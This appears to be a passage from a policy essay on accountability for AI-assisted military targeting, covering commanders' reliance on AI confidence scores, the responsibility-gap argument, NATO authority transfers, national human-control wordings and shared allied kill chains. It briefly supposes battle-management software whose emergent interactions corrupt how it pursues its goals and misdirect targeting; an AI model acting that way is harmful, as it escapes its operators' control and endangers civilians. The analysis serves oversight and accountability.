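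A commander can therefore act reasonably and still be wrong. Commanders can also rely on other people's expertise if it is reasonable to do so. For AI advice, that depends on whether anyone has tested the software in similar conditions, whether independent evidence supports the recommendation, whether there are signs of a mistake, and whether the decision can wait.

In the timber lorry case, the report about enemy engineers is independent of the software but does not concern these six vehicles. A drone could perhaps have filmed them from the side within the ten minutes. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so if nothing forced the commander to hurry, failing to order a second look was probably unreasonable. The approval is also hard to defend if the commander had read a warning that the software confused bridging trucks with timber lorries.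 But if the software had done well in trials on forest roads and the vehicles were about to reach the water, the commander may have acted reasonably even though the attack killed five civilians.

A 94% confidence score means a 94% chance of being right only if tests in similar terrain have shown that the software correctly identifies objects with that score 94% of the time. Commanders need not understand the mathematics, but they should know whether anyone has run those tests.

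Under this standard, a commander can also be faulted for ignoring a machine. The US Navy's investigation of the *Vincennes* found that the ship's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. As software improves, a commander who overrules it on a hunch may become harder to call reasonable. That would protect some civilians but also make commanders more tempted to accept every recommendation.

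An article in The Cove gives an example in which an ally's model recommends a target that the ally's intelligence officers have watched for sixteen hours. An Australian commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty to advise. The commander has no procedure for this and asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The strike goes well, but the commander worries about it for six months. The article argues that published Australian doctrine doesn't specify which standard applies.

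The paper proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer. They include whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, where the recommendation's data came from, and whether Australian rules permit the strike regardless of the ally's standard. Answering all five in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each. That is enough time to confirm that someone has already made a check, but not to make it, so a commander in this position can act reasonably only if other people have done most of the checking beforehand.

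The Cove also suggests that units flag recommendations that rely on an ally's data or a recently updated model. A flag would not stop a strike, but it would require better records and might trigger a review. This would help with accountability but would not protect the people at the target. The Cove's suggestion that a second person be required to approve strikes that carry a high risk to civilians would do more to protect them.

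### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think AI can cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they could have foreseen or controlled what caused it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control everything that a learning system does in new conditions.
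3. The system itself cannot bear blame.

Therefore, a learning system can cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

Interactions between systems make the second premise more plausible. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe "emergent behaviour", in which parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain. In battle-management software, this might corrupt how the system pursues its goals and lead to inaccurate targeting.

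The usual reply is that people who field, authorise and use a system stay answerable for it. They don't have to foresee a particular mistake, only the kind of mistake. Someone who drives on bald tyres doesn't know on which bend the car will skid, but they are to blame when it does. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that American policy likewise requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects to talk of a "human in the loop" partly because it ignores the people who shaped a system earlier. In the case of the lorries, those people matter as much as the commander:

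| Person | Duty | Possible failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Test the software on vehicles that look alike | Left timber lorries out of the tests |
| Official who fielded it | Allow only uses that the tests support | Permitted use in forests after tests on open roads |
| Staff officer | Pass on known errors | Kept a warning about timber lorries from the commander |
| Commander | Rely on the software only where this is reasonable | Approved the strike without a second look that was feasible |

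Any of these people who failed in their duty is to blame. If they all took proper care, nobody is to blame, but the same would be true if a careful human analyst had mistaken the lorries for bridging trucks, so accidents without a culprit are not peculiar to AI.

The argument is stronger when the failures are small. The developer tested too few lorries, the official read the test report quickly and the commander asked one question too few. Together these lapses killed five people, but perhaps none is serious enough to punish. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so it usually cannot convict someone for carelessness, although national military law may punish it as neglect of duty. A state can be liable when no individual is, because Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do and may require it to pay compensation for violations.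 There therefore seems to be a gap in criminal punishment, but armed forces can avoid a gap in accountability by assigning duties and checking whether people carry them out.

There is some evidence that the Pentagon doesn't always follow its own principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, which surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts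 by February 2026.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring still matter, because if nobody monitors the software in use, nobody learns that it confuses lorries with bridging trucks, and each person can truthfully claim not to have known. An organisation can therefore create a responsibility gap by failing to monitor its software, even if AI does not make one inevitable.

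### What nations hand over to NATO

In an allied operation, the people in the table may serve different countries. Under AJP-3, nations own their forces and transfer limited authority over them to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. He or she is responsible for every stage of NATO operations. Each nation sets conditions on the transfer, such as function, time and location. A nation might lend an artillery battalion for sixty days, for use only in the river sector. The NATO commander who receives the battalion needs to know about any such restrictions, which are called "caveats".

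When a nation places a unit under a NATO commander, it transfers a certain degree of authority over that unit, such as operational control. This degree determines whether the commander may reorganise the unit, give it missions or pass the authority on, or may do little more than coordinate plans with it. Commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received, so no NATO commander can permit automatic fire by guns whose nation forbids it.

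Nations always keep full command of their personnel, including authority over discipline. The staff officer who withheld the warning about lorries answers to the NATO commander for the task, but only the officer's own nation can discipline them. A single commander can therefore be responsible for an allied mission while each nation decides whether to punish its own personnel.

### National wordings

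Each nation also brings its own policy on human involvement. The table includes Australia, a non-NATO partner. The British and Australian entries come from The Cove, and the German entry comes from *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026).

| Country | Wording | Source and status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09, January 2023; the president ordered an update in June 2026 |
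| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight" | JSP 936, version 1.1, November 2024 |
| Germany | Rejects lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control | Coalition agreement of 2021, by a government that left office in 2025 |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and "proportionate controls" | Defence AI policy, March 2026; no detailed standard for operations |

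The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 update as the latest. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year. The new version was due by 3 September but does not appear to have been announced publicly, so the 2023 wording is the latest available to the public.

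The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" through whom authority, direction and control are exercised, which is hard to reconcile with leaving control to machines. The memorandum also states that commanders "remain responsible and accountable", but this concerns obligations on civil liberties and privacy, not mistaken strikes.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would set requirements for human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft defence bill for 2027. Systems would have to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The phrase is odd because people exercise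 judgement or power but bear responsibility. If Congress means that commanders and operators need real power over the weapon, it would be clearer to write that.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, and DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap where AI helps to develop targets. The software that mislabelled the lorries would probably fall into that gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring such software under the directive.

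British policy is closer to American policy than their wording suggests. JSP 936 is part of a wider framework that uses the term "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement suited to the context. Oktenli writes that the United States rejects this phrase, but DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon already applies such a standard in a disjointed form. The Cove calls the American, British and NATO wordings "siblings" because they all rest on the same law of war.

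None of these wordings specifies whether a person must approve each shot. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic defence system has exercised judgement before it fires, and a crew that watches it provides oversight. The differences that matter in combat are more likely to be in rules of engagement, many of which are secret.

### Two allies and one automated chain

Oktenli asks what happens when two allies share an automated kill chain but have different rules for using lethal force. Suppose the first ally requires a person to approve every strike, while the second permits automatic strikes inside a marked area. The first ally's drone finds a rocket launcher in that area, and the second ally's gun can hit it within 20 seconds. An officer from the first ally would need three minutes to check the target, but the launcher will drive away in two. The allies can either follow the first ally's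 rule and let the launcher escape, or follow the second's and fire without a check that the first ally considers essential.

AJP-3 partly answers the question, because national conditions apply to the forces that each nation transfers. If the first ally has restricted only its own weapons, the second ally's limit applies to the gun. If the first ally has also forbidden the use of its drone footage for automatic strikes, the chain may not use that footage to fire. The answer is unclear if the first ally never considered whether to restrict its data. For disagreements between organisations, NATO advises the coordinating officer to seek agreement by discussion and then refer the matter to a higher authority, but 20 seconds is too short for this.

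Oktenli identifies three parties that could be responsible: the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensors and data prompted the shot, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. He thinks nobody has designated one of them in advance. He also rejects the answer that the coalition's commander decides, because automation is meant to run faster than the commander's deliberation. That reasoning holds for each shot, but a commander can choose before the operation which limit the settings impose, and is responsible for that choice.

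Shared chains are likely to become more common. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal*, the allies pledged at their Ankara summit to make capabilities such as drones, AI models and a "warfighting cloud" interoperable. Older data links mostly exchange targets that one ally's system has already identified. Newer systems can combine raw data from many sensors, so five nations may each contribute part of the evidence for a strike. Looking for one state whose sensors prompted the strike would then make little sense.

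### Machine-readable limits

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before joining a shared system. The system would apply the most restrictive threshold by default and record which one it applied. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in their exercises. In the example, the gun would not fire and the launcher would escape, but the first ally would not unknowingly take part in a strike its own rules forbade.

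NATO's version of Maven can already keep an image out of targeting if the nation that supplied it requires this, so building national conditions into software is practical. Limits on lethal action are harder to encode. Official American guidance describes "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberately flexible, according to Oktenli. Somebody would have to turn the phrase into settings such as an area, a confidence score and an approval rule. Making governments do this would be useful, but some may prefer to stay vague or keep their limits secret. An enemy who obtained the settings could learn how to prevent the system from firing.

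It may also be unclear which limit is the most restrictive. One ally might require human approval but accept 85% confidence, while another permits automatic fire only above 95%. The cautious solution is to apply both conditions, but applying every ally's conditions in a large coalition could block most strikes. If ten allies each permitted 90% of proposed strikes and their objections were independent, all ten would permit only about 35%. Their objections would probably overlap, so the real share would be higher.

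Blocking a strike can lead to soldiers' deaths. If a rocket launcher is about to fire at a barracks, the most restrictive national limit may prevent a strike on the launcher that the soldiers' own government would have allowed. The allies could agree on a separate limit for defence against an attack in progress, but they would also have to define such an attack.

Even if allies set the same limits, the effects may differ. Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reports that Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, told a conference that allies have to ask whose model they are using, with what training data and what confidence threshold. For example, if two models each give an object a score of 94%, but the first is right in 94 of 100 such cases and the second in 80, a shared threshold of 94% would let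 through more than three times as many errors at that score from the second model.

Lynch wants a common AI model and interface for NATO and its commercial partners. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* explains why this may not be enough. If one ally's computer is overloaded, a check may miss its deadline and the software may switch to a fallback procedure, while the same software on another ally's computer proceeds normally. The article also cites an experiment in which a language model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical prompts, although its settings should have removed random variation. The experiment concerned text, not weapons, so it does not show how often military systems would disagree, but allies could find out by replaying the same mission data on each nation's equipment under heavy load.

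Summers, in War on the Rocks, wants allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate these systems, on which judgements must be left to humans. That would remove some conflicts between national limits, but it would not identify who is at fault when a strike meets every limit and is still wrong. The timber lorries might have passed both allies' tests, and Oktenli's record would then show only that the system had applied the limits correctly.

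The allies could settle part of this in the agreement under which they join the chain. Each nation would answer for the quality of its data, the owner of the gun for firing it, and the commander for the settings. All of them would have to give their records to a joint inquiry. Otherwise, the nation whose officer withheld the warning about timber lorries could keep it from the inquiry, which might then wrongly conclude that nobody had known.
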